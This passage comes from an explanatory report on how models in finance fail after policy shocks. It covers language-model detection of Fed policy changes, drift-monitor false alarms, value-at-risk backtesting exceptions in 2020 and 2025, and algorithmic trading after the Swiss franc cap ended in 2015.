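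Adding PCMCI to the text-only method raised the number of events detected from 20 to 23 but also raised the number of unmatched dates from three to seven, so F1 stayed at 0.82. Yi and colleagues describe all seven as early signals or smaller policy shifts, such as a June 2019 meeting that hinted at July's rate cut. They made that judgement after seeing the dates, so it is generous. The combination scored 0.82 only at the best of five thresholds for how confident the language model must be before it accepts a detector's date. At the other four, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.77. Rerunning the same prompt changed the score by up to 0.03. The researchers conclude that the combination matches the text-only method but does not improve on it.

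### The events each method missed

The text-only method missed five events outright:

- Ben Bernanke's 2013 remarks about slowing the Fed's bond purchases, which set off the "taper tantrum"
- the promise in December 2014 to be "patient" about raising rates
- the March 2021 projections that first showed rate rises in 2023
- the half-point rise of May 2022, when the Fed also began to shrink its balance sheet
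- the rate rise of March 2023, soon after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

It also produced only one date, 30 January 2019, for both the December 2018 rate rise and the change in policy direction the following month.

The combination gained three events from PCMCI: December 2018, March 2021 and March 2023. When the researchers asked the language model to accept a detector's date only if it found a major policy change, the combination lost the March 2021 and March 2023 events. No method found the May 2022 event.

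PCMCI on its own missed 17 events, including the December 2015 rate rise. Some of the other detectors' apparent misses come from the scoring rule. Three of these detectors proposed 11 March 2022, five days before the first rate rise of that year. The rule matched that date to an event in December 2021, 86 days earlier, and so counted the March rise as missed.

### Whether the detection was really same-day

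Yi and colleagues report that the text method usually detected a policy change on the day it happened, because it uses the minutes "as soon as they become public". But the Fed publishes minutes three weeks after the decision, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting calendars, statements, and minutes (2021-2027)*. The paper's results show that the researchers dated the minutes by the meeting rather than the release. For example, they record no delay for the decision of 3 November 2021, although the Fed released those minutes on 24 November. They record a 20-day delay for the new inflation framework of 27 August 2020, which puts the detection on 16 September, the last day of the next meeting.

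The statistical check takes even longer, because it needs 90 days of data after the proposed date. For the November 2021 decision, the system could not have confirmed a break until 1 February 2022. The Fed changed policy again on 15 December, within the 90-day window used to test the first change.

The check made no difference to the score in this experiment, because all 23 proposals passed. When the researchers repeated the study with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all 27 of its proposals passed too. A live system could therefore have skipped the check and raised its alarm after three weeks. But because the check rejected nothing, these results give little evidence that it can reject a bad proposal. Running it on meetings where policy did not change would show whether it can. The experiment used only the minutes of Fed meetings. The Fed also issues a short statement on the day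 of each decision, and a system that read it could cut the delay to a few minutes.

The language model was also trained on text written after the events, so it may have had information that December 2015 was a turning point before it was given the minutes. The researchers drafted the list of events with a different company's model, so no model was graded against its own output. But both models were trained on much the same written history, including accounts of famous meetings. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek gave a similar F1 of 0.83 for text alone, but this result has the same weakness.

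Fernández-Fuertes (2025) was more careful about dates in *Monetary Policy Shocks*, which studies how much Fed decisions surprised investors. For each meeting, the language models read only documents that the Fed had released beforehand. This prevents them from reading later documents, but it doesn't address what they had already learned in training.

A live trial would need a language model whose training ended before the trial began, with its prompts and thresholds fixed in advance. The trial would have to date each document by its release and log every alarm as it occurred. People who had not seen the alarms would have to decide which policy changes counted. The trial would also take years, because the 26 listed events average fewer than two a year.

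Even after a successful trial, a bank would have to work out which of its models depend on the old policy and how wrong they now are, which is the harder part of the problem. Most of the 26 events were front-page news, and a bank does not need software to learn that interest rates have risen.

### False alarms on data that has not changed

Data monitors are still needed to detect unannounced changes and to measure the effects of announced ones. The Treasury study could search the whole history, whereas a live monitor has to detect a change using only the data so far. Early research often tested an easier task. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), for example, mainly used simulated shifts in images and compared one batch of data with another.

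Two recent contests show the difference between testing for a break in complete data and detecting one in real time. In 2025 ADIA Lab, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, gave entrants complete data series and asked whether each had changed at a marked point. *Structural Break Detection*, by the seventh-placed entrant, reports that its method ranked a series with a break above a series without one in about 88% of pairs. In ADIA Lab's *Structural Break* (2026), according to the contest's host, CrunchDAO, data arrive one step at a time, the break can come anywhere, and entrants must update their answer after every step.

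A live monitor also has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census records with 14 inputs. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference sample, so every alarm was false. The population stability index, with the usual threshold of 0.2, raised alarms on the following number of days:

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm (of 30) |
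|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0 |

Yurdakul's formula explains the top row. With ten bands and 50 records, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18, which is close to the threshold. A small lender that checked its applicants every day could therefore get an alarm every day, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. It also detected a large artificial shift in age on up to 90% of days. Another common method, maximum mean discrepancy, also raised few false alarms, but with its standard settings it detected almost none of the shifts.

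### Monitors on real and simulated shifts

Data on real, abrupt shifts with known dates are scarce. Many researchers use INSECTS, a collection of sensor recordings of flying insects. A model must identify the insects while the temperature changes. These shifts are physically real but unrelated to finance or policy.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten drift monitors on 16 datasets, including INSECTS. All ten track a model's errors, so they depend on outcomes arriving promptly. The benchmark treats a second alarm about the same change as a repeat, whereas earlier studies often counted it as a false alarm. Abrupt changes were generally easier to detect than gradual ones. No monitor was best on every measure. ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley, a relative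 of CUSUM, had few false alarms but reacted more slowly. All the monitors ran with default settings, and tuning might have changed their rankings.

The model being monitored can matter as much as the monitor. In a preliminary test on simulated data, Iovine and colleagues attached a monitor called DDM to two models. It averaged 238,456 observations between false alarms with one model and 1,408 with the other. A bank therefore cannot assume that a monitor that works on one of its models will work on another.

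Some shifts are also harmless. *What Changed* (Oda, 2026) tests monitors on simulated streams of 20,000 cases. Halfway through, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed in some streams, only the inputs changed in others, and nothing changed in the rest. A monitor that watched only inputs missed every change in the relation, as theory predicts. Monitors that watched errors raised alarms even when the relation was intact, because the new cases were less familiar to the model. Oda's own method measures changes in the inputs and changes in the relation separately. It made no mistakes in 40 runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but it needed 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change. Oda's version of WATCH, the betting-based monitor described earlier, detected the sharpest changes within 51 cases but missed three of five subtler ones.

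Telling the two kinds of drift apart can save a firm from retraining a sound model. After one change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. After a change in inputs alone, retraining used 2,000 labelled outcomes and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

Oda also delayed the outcomes. Without a delay, the method detected a change in the relation after 1,300 cases. Detection took 2,300 cases when outcomes were delayed by 1,000 cases, and 3,300 when they were delayed by 2,000. The delays did not slow detection of changes in the inputs.

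*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect failures without waiting for outcomes, by measuring how much several models disagree about new cases. It reports few false alarms when a shift is harmless. But in the 1,000-loan example the applicants are the same as before, so models trained on the old data would disagree no more than they used to.

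An AI agent can also choose the monitor. *EvoTS-Agent* (Jiang, Langham-Lopez et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes and tests change-detection programs for financial data, then keeps the one that scores best on past breaks. Someone has to label those breaks first, which is difficult for a policy with no precedent.

### When detecting a change makes predictions worse

Many systems reset their model whenever a monitor raises an alarm. Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models*, tested whether this helps. They simulated four types of data, with 500 streams of each type and one abrupt change per stream, and tried three monitors with three kinds of model. Every model learned continuously from new cases, and an alarm made it start again from scratch.

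Resetting the model promptly reduced errors after a severe change, such as one that reversed the correct answers, but could do harm after a mild one. In one of the four types of data, error was higher in streams where the monitor correctly detected the change than in streams where it missed it, because a reset also discards knowledge that is still valid. More false alarms were associated with higher error in 26 of the 36 combinations of data, monitor and model, and with lower error in only two. Slower detection was associated with higher error in 23 combinations.

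These models received every outcome immediately, so they could start relearning at once. A lender's labels arrive too late for that, so it has more reason to keep the old model running with an overlay until it knows how severe the change is.

### Models that adapt without retraining

Some newer forecasting models can adjust to a change without retraining. They are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and they infer the current pattern from recent data in their input, an ability called in-context learning. Most theory about in-context learning assumes that the pattern stays the same throughout the input.

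Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained transformers on simulated sequences of 30 examples, each consisting of inputs and an outcome. Partway through each sequence, the linear relation between inputs and outcome changed once. In training, the change came at a random point between the 10th and 20th examples. In 5,000 test sequences, it always came at the 12th.

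The researchers varied what information the transformer had about the date of the change. A version that had the date in advance stopped applying the old relation at the right moment, and its error rose only to about the level expected of a model that has not yet seen any data. Versions without advance notice kept applying the old relation, and their errors rose to almost ten times that level. A version that received the date just after the change recovered after one bad prediction, while those that had to infer it needed several more examples.

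The uninformed transformer's errors closely matched those of the best available strategy, which is to calculate the probability of each possible change date and average the corresponding forecasts. Before the change, the uninformed versions were less accurate than the version that was given the date, because they had to allow for a change that had not yet happened. They also had an advantage that no bank has, since every training sequence contained exactly one change, always in the same stretch.

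Old data sometimes remained useful. In another test, the new relation was almost the exact reverse of the old one, and the transformer learned to invert what it had learned earlier instead of discarding it. This worked because its training had included many such reversals.

Dudley and colleagues then gave policy dates to an existing forecasting model without retraining it. One test used records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, a period with several changes in government policy. For forecasts made shortly before a policy change, including the date reduced the error by about 25%. The advantage faded as data from the new conditions arrived. Every version of the model also received a label stating whether the policy would push cases up or down, which a forecaster would not always know in advance.

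The other test predicted the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 share index. Giving the model the number of business days to or from the nearest Fed announcement produced the lowest average error for both. But most Fed announcements do not cause a regime shift, so this is mainly evidence that the calendar contains useful information. The researchers supplied the date in both tests, so neither shows that the model can detect a real policy change. A bank could apply the idea to scheduled changes, such as the end of a relief programme, but not to a surprise like the Swiss National Bank's in 2015.

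### Training lending models on artificial shocks

A lender could also try to prepare its model in advance. In *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers*, Varshavskiy, Boboeva and colleagues (2025) used a neural network called zGAN to generate artificial borrowers, which they added to the training data of models that predict loan default. Some resembled ordinary borrowers, and others were outliers with extreme values, such as a very unusual exchange rate. Six of the seven researchers work at zypl.ai, the company that developed zGAN.

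One study tested outliers on private loan data from Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan and on public data from the US lender Lending Club. For Tajikistan and Lending Club, the shock was a trade conflict, which the study dated to 22 March 2018, when the US government announced tariffs on Chinese goods. For Azerbaijan, the shock was an armed conflict, and the Uzbek data had no identified shock. Policy therefore caused the shock in at most two of the four datasets.

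The researchers trained eight kinds of model, from boosted decision trees to neural networks, on data from before the shock. They then trained each again on an equal mix of real and artificial borrowers, with outliers making up between 0% and 100% of the artificial ones. They repeated every comparison on 51 random splits of the data and scored each setting, with a score above zero meaning that the artificial data made the model more stable.

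Varshavskiy and colleagues report an improvement in 135 of 256 settings, or 53%, though their tables contain only 118 scores that do not round to zero. The evidence for including outliers is even weaker. Only 59 of the 224 settings with outliers scored higher than the same model trained on artificial data without them. The best share of outliers was 0% for Tajikistan, 5% for Azerbaijan, 50% for Uzbekistan and 100% for Lending Club, so a lender could not have known in advance which share to choose.

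The scores are also a poor measure of the size of any benefit. A lead of 0.005 in ranking accuracy after the shock is enough to push one of the formula's main factors to 99% of its maximum. The formula also uses only ranking accuracy, not calibration, so it would have rated the failing model in the 1,000-loan example as stable.

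## Bank market-risk models during market shocks

Large banks monitor their live market-risk models for drift. Each day a bank predicts how much its trading portfolio could lose. It learns the result a day later, a much shorter label delay than in lending, where it may take months to learn whether a prediction was right. If losses exceed the prediction too often, the bank must hold more capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The models are conventional statistical ones.

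### How banks calculate value at risk

At the 99% level, a bank expects its loss to exceed its value at risk on one trading day in 100, but value at risk does not measure how large the excess will be.

A common method, historical simulation, calculates how today's portfolio would respond to the market movements of each of the last 250 or so trading days. The 99% value at risk is then roughly the third-largest loss. One terrible day adds only one loss to the list, so it can take several such days for the estimate to reflect a crisis. JPMorgan Chase, which simulates losses from 12 months of past market changes, acknowledges in its regulatory report for the second quarter of 2025 that losses can exceed the estimate more or less often than expected if volatility differs materially from that of those 12 months.

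GARCH models react faster. They forecast the next day's variance (the square of its volatility) from the latest return, *r*, and the latest variance, σ²:

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α*r*²ₜ + βσ²ₜ

The bank estimates ω, α and β from past data. A larger α makes the volatility forecast react more strongly to the latest movement. The closer α + β is to 1, the longer volatility takes to return to its usual level. If returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% value at risk is 2.33 times the forecast volatility.

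### Backtesting and the capital multiplier

A backtesting exception is a day on which the loss exceeds the predicted value at risk. Once a quarter, US banks with large trading businesses count their exceptions over the previous 250 trading days. The count sets a multiplier, *m*, in the formula for their minimum capital:

capital = *m* × (value at risk + stressed value at risk) + other charges

Stressed value at risk is the same calculation as ordinary value at risk, but with data from a year of severe market stress. For capital, both figures cover losses over ten days, while backtesting uses a one-day figure.

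The multipliers in the table below come from *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a study by Federal Reserve staff. The last column is the chance that a correct model would produce at least that many exceptions, if exceptions on different days are independent.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Rise in this part of capital | Chance with a correct model |
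|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 3.00 | none | – |
| 5 | 3.40 | 13% | 10.8% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 17% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 22% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 33% | 0.03% |

JPMorgan reached six exceptions in the second quarter of 2025. Its average value at risk was $211 million and its average stressed value at risk was $441 million. With a multiplier of 3.5, the bank needed about $2,282 million of capital for these two measures, $326 million more than the $1,956 million it would have needed with a multiplier of 3.0. The increase was about 4% of the $8.3 billion it needed for all its market risks.

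Risk.net's *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports the increase in risk-weighted assets (RWAs) rather than capital. Regulators convert capital into RWAs by multiplying it by 12.5, so $326 million becomes $4.1 billion.

The exception count is a crude drift monitor. A correct model has about an 11% chance of triggering a higher multiplier in any 250-day period, and a 68% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate periods. If losses exceed a model's estimate on 2% of days, twice the intended rate, there is still a 44% chance of four or fewer exceptions, which is too few to raise the multiplier.

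The count also doesn't reflect when the exceptions happen. A correct model would have two or more exceptions in the same week only about once in 1,000 weeks, so two in a week is strong evidence that something has changed. But in the US table, they count the same as two exceptions six months apart.

*Systemic Risk Surveillance* (Dimitriadis and Hoga, 2026) presents a daily monitor that addresses both problems. It checks whether exceptions occur at the right rate and independently of one another, and its thresholds limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

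### The exceptions of March 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic caused the market crash of March 2020, which was the most severe test of these models since the 2008 financial crisis. Policy responses, including business closures and two emergency interest-rate cuts by the Federal Reserve, were part of the shock, but the evidence on banks' exceptions does not separate the effects of these policies from those of the virus.

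Abboud and colleagues collected data from 25 banks, nine of which the Federal Reserve supervises as systemically important. Those nine had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. A correct model would average about 0.6 exceptions a quarter and have a chance below one in 20,000 of producing six or more.

The exceptions jumped at the start of March and stayed frequent until nearly the end of the month. On the days they occurred, the nine banks' portfolios lost $6.3 billion in total by the backtesting measure. Many exceptions involved several businesses at once. Trading in credit, such as corporate bonds, contributed to 50 of the 57, interest-rate trading to 32 and share trading to 20. A monitor that covered only one market would have missed some of the failures.

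### Stale data and stale parameters

To find out whether better models would have coped, Abboud and colleagues tested six model versions on four simple portfolios. One tracked the S&P 500 share index, one Treasury bonds and one corporate bonds, while the fourth held equal amounts of all three. Some versions used week-old data, because banks can take time to load the latest market data. Others kept the parameters ω, α and β that the researchers had estimated in 2019.

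| Model | Shares | Treasury bonds | Corporate bonds | Mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, current data, parameters updated daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, current data, parameters updated biweekly | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, current data, 2019 parameters | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, week-old data, 2019 parameters | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Historical simulation, current data | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
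| Historical simulation, week-old data | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

On the mixed portfolio, old parameters added three exceptions and week-old data added two more. For shares and corporate bonds taken separately, week-old data added more exceptions than old parameters did. Updating the parameters daily was no better than updating them biweekly, so a bank could have prevented most of the avoidable exceptions without re-estimating its model every day.

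Old parameters matter even when the data are current, because they determine how strongly the model reacts to the data. Between 6 and 28 March, the researchers' estimate of α rose from 0.286 to 0.394, and β rose slightly, from 0.587 to 0.602. If volatility is 2% a day and the portfolio then falls by 6%, the earlier parameters give a value at risk of 8.3% of the portfolio for the next day, and the later ones give 9.5%. These figures ignore ω, which rounds to zero.

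The later parameters also predict a much slower return to calm. Half of any rise in variance takes more than eight months to disappear, compared with about five trading days under the earlier parameters. A bank that kept the earlier parameters was therefore assuming that the turmoil would soon fade, much like the old model in the default-rate example.

Abboud and colleagues interpret the new estimates as evidence that the market's structure had changed, but this evidence is weak. The estimate of α rose by only about one standard error, and the old and new estimates each use about a year of data, most of which they share.

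Even the most up-to-date model had six exceptions on the mixed portfolio, about ten times the expected number. GARCH can respond to a large market move only after it has happened. The most outdated version had 11 exceptions, so current data and parameters could prevent at most five of them.

Banks' own models seem to have been slow too. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), a study of individual trading desks, found that exceptions in the previous ten business days helped to predict new ones, and did so more during the crisis than in 2019. Recent exceptions should not have predictive value if a model takes in new information promptly. The level of the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, also predicted exceptions. The VIX is public, so the banks' models were not making full use of the information available.

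### Why the banks still made money

Backtesting assumes that a bank holds the previous evening's portfolio all day without trading, and it leaves out fees and interest. This makes it a fair test of a model whose forecast was based only on that portfolio, but the resulting profit or loss can be very different from what the bank actually earned.

Abboud and colleagues had figures on new trades for eight of the systemic banks in March 2020. At the banks with enough exceptions to risk a higher multiplier, profits on new positions more than covered the losses on old ones. Trading volumes rose during the crash, and banks earned money by dealing with customers.

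The revenue shows that the banks could absorb the model's errors, not that the model was right. That revenue also depended on customers continuing to trade. In 2008 trading dried up and banks made significant losses, so a bank that relied on trading revenue to cover exceptions would have been least protected in a crisis of that kind.

### The decision to exclude the exceptions

Under the normal rule, the March exceptions would have raised banks' minimum capital by about $3.3 billion, or 9% of their total requirement for market risk. US regulators prevented this increase in two stages. They first let banks keep their multipliers from 31 December 2019 until the end of September 2020. *Market Risk* (2020), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, publicly announced this first step on 1 May. After collecting more data, regulators excluded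 every exception from 6 to 27 March. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, which they attributed mostly to month-end revaluations and problems at individual banks.

They attributed the exceptions to the market rather than the models. The banks' average of 6.3 exceptions was close to the six for the best model in the staff test, even though real portfolios are much more complicated. Some market movements were also far larger than supervisors had imagined. In the first quarter of 2020, the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds fell by 1.34 percentage points from peak to trough, compared with a fall of 0.60 percentage points in the severe scenario the Federal Reserve had published that February.

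Another argument for relief was that higher capital requirements could make the crash worse. Value at risk was already rising with volatility, so requirements were going up even without a higher multiplier. Regulators feared that a further increase, just as portfolios were losing money, would lead banks to lend less and to stop buying and selling for customers.

The argument against the regulators' decision is that it turned off a warning just when the warning was triggered. Abboud and colleagues write that the multiplier is meant to allow for misspecified models, including models that miss changes in the distribution of returns over time. It is therefore supposed to cover violent market changes. A bank is less to blame for underestimating risk if every available model does so, but its estimate is still too low.

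The comparison with the best test model is also less reassuring than it looks. Banks have reason to set their estimates high in normal times, because too many exceptions raise their capital requirements. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that this caution may have reduced the number of exceptions in March. A slow model that started with a high estimate could therefore have had the same number of exceptions as a fast one. The relief did not separate slow models from fast ones either, because it excluded March exceptions for all banks, including any bank using week-old data.

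US regulators treat a regime shift as a possible reason for leniency when deciding whether to depart from the standard multiplier. According to their joint answer, reproduced in regreport.info's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020), they usually ask first whether such a shift has occurred. Their examples are abrupt, unusual moves in interest rates or currencies, important political events and natural disasters. This list includes many of the shocks that a policy decision can cause. It also covers more than lasting changes in economic relationships, since an abnormal currency movement may reverse within days.

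A regulator can suspend the capital penalty for back-testing exceptions while still counting them as a warning. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the higher multiplier by reducing their capital for risks that value at risk leaves out. The exceptions still counted, but they did not raise total requirements. However, this approach reduces protection against risks missing from the model at a time when the model is performing badly.

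The US regulators investigated before they excluded anything, and their staff published the results. That is better than ignoring a warning or altering the model until the warning stops, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it changed the assumptions behind a warning about interest-rate risk. But the data supported a more selective remedy, in which regulators could have waived the extra capital for everyone and still required banks with delayed data or old parameters to fix those problems.

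Newer international rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, reduce the conflict between warning and penalty. They base capital only on losses in stressed conditions, so a volatile month should not raise it as sharply. Under these rules, an individual trading desk with too many exceptions can also lose permission to use its own model and have to use a more conservative standard formula. The multiplier remains, however, and regulators can still waive both it and the loss of model permission in a crisis.

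### The tariff announcement of April 2025

On 2 April 2025, President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs on US imports, and markets around the world fell sharply in response.

US banks recorded 34 exceptions in the second quarter, according to Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. That was the highest number since the first quarter of 2020, when they had 207. At the largest banks, the counts were far lower than in 2020:

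| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Pandemic, with policy responses | US tariff announcement |
| Exceptions at US banks | 207 | 34 |
| Large banks | 6.3 on average at nine banks | Two each at Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, one at Morgan Stanley |
| Multiplier | Regulators excluded most exceptions | JPMorgan's rose to 3.5 |

Policy shocks can be as severe as pandemics. The worst of the tariff shock was short, though, because the government suspended the highest rates for most countries after a week. For value-at-risk models, it was therefore more like a brief, severe disturbance than a regime shift, whatever its lasting effects on trade.

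As in 2020, exceptions coincided with healthy revenue. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that Goldman lost $295 million on its two exception days, while its trading revenue averaged $119 million a day over the quarter. JPMorgan lost $188 million on two days, while its trading revenue averaged $139 million a day. The revenue figures include fees and same-day trades, which backtesting leaves out.

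The tariffs only partly caused JPMorgan's higher multiplier. Four of the bank's six exceptions had happened in the previous six months. Global Trading's *JP Morgan, BofA, Morgan Stanley lost $473m on six trading days* (2025) describes losses at the three banks in the last quarter of 2024, well before the announcement. With four exceptions, JPMorgan would have kept the minimum multiplier of 3.0, but the two in the tariff quarter pushed it over the threshold. People familiar with the bank told Global Trading that the rule raised the multiplier automatically.

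The regulators' 2020 definition could easily have covered the tariff announcement, a major political event, yet JPMorgan's multiplier still rose. Bank sources in Europe told Risk.net that it was too early to tell whether regulators needed to intervene (*Tariff turbulence piles pressure on banks’ VAR models*). A bank therefore cannot know in advance whether an exception during a policy shock will count against it, which weakens its incentive to prepare.

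Two European banks, BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, also had two exceptions each in April, as Risk.net reported in *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April*. A correct model would produce two or more exceptions in a month less than 2% of the time. Deutsche's count over 250 days reached four, and a fifth would have raised its capital multiplier.

Two academic studies suggest why some models coped with the tariff shock better than others. Dimitriadis and Hoga applied their monitor to forecasts of how badly large US banks' shares would do when the whole market was in distress. One model assumed that correlations between returns never change, while the other let them vary daily. The monitor rejected the fixed-correlation model in volatile periods that included the 2008 crisis, the pandemic and the tariff shock. It did not reject the more flexible model, but this is only modest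 support for that model because joint extremes are rare. At the 95% levels Dimitriadis and Hoga give as an example, they should occur on about one day in 400.

*Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) tested a model that learns from price movements within each day. Most of its exceptions were isolated surprises, such as those at the Brexit referendum of June 2016 and on 4 April 2025, two days after the tariff announcement. A long run of exceptions would have suggested that the model was reacting too late. Banks can shorten such a run by updating the model faster, but no model based on past prices can anticipate an unexpected announcement.

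Updating faster requires timely data, which some banks still struggled to get five years after the pandemic. Energy Risk's *Tariff turmoil tests limits of market risk playbooks* reports that banks had to speed up their risk management after the tariff announcement, and that the biggest problem for some was getting timely and complete data.

An exception stays in the count for 250 trading days, even if the bank fixes its model immediately. Walker's *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* (2026) reports that Goldman recorded three more exceptions in the first quarter of 2026 and that its multiplier rose above 3 for the first time in over a decade. A multiplier above 3 requires at least five exceptions, so at least two must have occurred earlier in the 250-day window, which began around the time of the tariff announcement. Buttle's *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers*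 (2026) reports that exceptions at US banks then more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

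## Trading algorithms after surprise decisions in Switzerland and China

A trading algorithm's response to a policy decision can change the prices that its owner and other firms then face, because the algorithm places orders, whereas a value-at-risk model only measures losses. Such responses moved prices after Switzerland abandoned its exchange-rate cap in January 2015 and during China's stock-market interventions in early 2024. The algorithms ranged from simple rules for executing customers' orders to statistical models that choose shares. Firms disclose so little about them that outsiders can seldom tell which used machine learning.

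### The end of the franc cap

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by promising to buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities. Its head repeated the promise on 18 December 2014, and on 12 January 2015 another member of its governing board called the cap on the franc a cornerstone of policy. A program that searched central-bank statements for warnings would have found only reassurance before the SNB abolished the cap on 15 January at 9:30 GMT.

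The market took about 44 seconds to react to the Swiss National Bank's (SNB) press release, so an algorithm that could read it would have had time to cancel its orders. The franc then rose by more than 30% against the euro within minutes. For a few seconds, nobody on EBS, the main electronic platform for trading the franc, was offering to buy euros for francs at any price. An even earlier signal was a sharp drop in orders to sell francs on EBS in the last seconds before the 9:30 release, probably because the SNB was withdrawing its own.

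*Judgement Day* (Breedon, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses EBS records from 5 to 23 January 2015, which show whether each trader used a manual screen or a computer connection. The records also separate banks' computers from those of other professional firms, such as hedge funds. Computers accounted for about 60% of euro-franc trading.

These labels are imperfect. EBS estimates that about 30% of banks' computer trading comes from programs that pass on customers' orders. Some of those orders are forced sales, which happen when a customer's deposit no longer covers the losses on a position. The human group may also include the SNB.

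### What people and algorithms did

Traders supply liquidity when they leave an order open for others to accept, and consume it when they accept someone else's order. Each cell below gives the euro-franc figure for 5–14 January, then the figure for 15 January.

| | Human traders | Banks' computers | Other firms' computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of liquidity supplied | 38.8% → 68.4% | 54.1% → 25.1% | 7.1% → 6.5% |
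| Share of liquidity consumed | 19.4% → 34.9% | 42.0% → 26.7% | 38.6% → 38.4% |
| Median spread charged, in hundredths of 1% | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.21 → 1.22 | 0.21 → 1.91 |
| Share of price volatility | 17.4% → 1.0% | 45.0% → 90.7% | 37.6% → 8.3% |
| Share of efficient price changes | 4.4% → 69.2% | 0.3% → 18.1% | 31.5% → 0.9% |

The withdrawal of liquidity came mainly from the banks' computers, whose share of supply fell by more than half. Other firms' computers had supplied little before the announcement, and their share hardly changed, but the spread they charged was about nine times as large. The spread is the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices at that moment.

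The researchers removed orders that matched the SNB's known habits, such as prices ending in 00 or 50, to check whether its own trading explained the human figures. Removing them lowered the human share of supply on 15 January only from 68% to 64%. The decline in banks' net supply (what they supplied minus what they consumed) was also no longer statistically significant, but the decline in banks' share of supply remained significant.

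The volatility row attributes each price change to whoever accepted the open order. This measure squares each price change, so a few trades at extreme prices can dominate it. From 9:30 to 9:50, banks' computers accepted the open orders for 61% of the volume and caused more than three-quarters of the franc's rise.

Some volatility is useful because prices have to move when the facts change. The last row therefore covers only price changes that reflect new information, estimated with a statistical model of orders and prices over five-minute periods. Human orders contributed 69% of these changes on 15 January, up from 4%. The share that no group's orders explain, which the researchers attribute to public information, fell from 64% to 12%. The figures for 15 January are rough because a nine-hour trading day has only 108 five-minute periods, 18 of them before the announcement.

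Banks' computers caused most of the volatility but contributed much less of the information. Breedon and colleagues suggest that some of the banks' programs were automatically hedging options. A bank that has sold options on a rising franc may have to buy more francs as the price goes up, which pushes the price up further. Other firms' computers probably ran trading strategies similar to the banks' own but did not cause a similar jump in volatility, so the researchers suspect that programs passing on customers' orders also contributed. If so, many of the algorithms were working as designed, and a test of forecasting accuracy would not have found a fault.

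Exchange rates also became inconsistent with one another more often. If a trader can change euros into francs, francs into dollars and dollars back into euros at a profit, at least one of the three rates is out of line. Before the announcement, such opportunities existed in 0.004% of tenth-of-a-second periods, with an average profit of about 0.1%. On 15 January they existed in 0.9% of periods, with an average profit of 1.8%. Algorithms normally trade on these gaps until they close, but in the following week they no longer measurably did so.

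The damage stayed mostly within the franc markets. In euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading, banks' algorithms supplied somewhat less liquidity that day, but other firms' algorithms made up the difference.

*Judgment day* (2023), the journal version of the study, adds that the SNB at first stepped aside and later helped steady the market, more by signalling than by trading. People could interpret those signals most easily, which may be why human traders were so important to the recovery. Trading agents built on language models can now read such signals too, but they may understand a statement and still trade badly.

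This evidence covers only one day on one platform, and currency markets have changed since. By 2020, trading had become more automated and had spread across more platforms, according to the Bank for International Settlements report *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020).

### When many firms switch off together

A firm that kept its old orders open on 15 January could have lost heavily. If it bought €1 million at 1.20 francs per euro and the euro then fell to 1.00, it would have lost 200,000 francs. When a model's main assumption has just stopped holding, the obvious fallback is to cancel the firm's orders and wait.

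But a firm that switches off its algorithm also withdraws orders that other firms need. Suppose ten firms each offer to buy €10 million at close to the current price, and a customer has to sell €30 million. If one firm switches off, the other nine can still buy the full amount. If eight switch off, the remaining two will buy only €20 million, and the customer must sell the last €10 million to whoever will take it, perhaps at a far lower price. That price may then breach the loss limits of the two firms that stayed, so decisions that were sensible for each firm together make the crash worse.

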